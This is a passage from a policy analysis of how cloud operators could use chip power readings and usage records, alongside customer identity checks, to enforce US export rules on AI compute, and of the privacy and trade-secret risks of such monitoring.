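Power readings also do not show what a model is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the November rule by pointing to models that could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Shavit notes that harmful and useful models are trained on the same hardware and differ in their code and data. Power readings therefore could not confirm INF Tech's statement that it does no military research.

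Monitoring and KYC checks therefore work best together. Once a KYC check has established that a tenant has a Chinese parent company, usage records can show whether the tenant has exceeded the limit, and perhaps whether its work qualifies for the exception.

Usage records can also reveal that an identity check went wrong. Suppose a Singapore reseller rents 5,000 chips and says it serves 50 small local companies. If network traffic shows all 5,000 chips working on one training job for six weeks, the reseller's account is probably false. The operator would then have reason to ask who the real customer was, although the traffic would not identify them.

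An operator that has seen such evidence can no longer easily claim ignorance, so some operators will prefer to look only at their invoices unless BIS requires monitoring or gives credit for it.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Monthly totals of chip-hours reveal little about a tenant beyond the size of its operations. More detailed readings are riskier. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips exposed the design and weights of AI models, and other work that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. An inspector who needs to know only whether a job is training should therefore collect the coarsest readings that can show this.

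Even a simple usage graph can be commercially valuable. A competitor that knew when Moonshot's training run ended could guess when its next model would be released.

Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies keep the detailed records and give regulators only summaries, unless an investigation requires more. The companies could also report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Their contracts would have to state what data the companies collect, how long they keep it and who can see it.

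That arrangement is easier to set up within one country than between several. Indosat would give a foreign government information about its customers, who may include Indonesian banks and ministries, and it might need permission under local privacy law. It could limit the reports to tenants whose ultimate parent is in China, but it would first have to identify those tenants.
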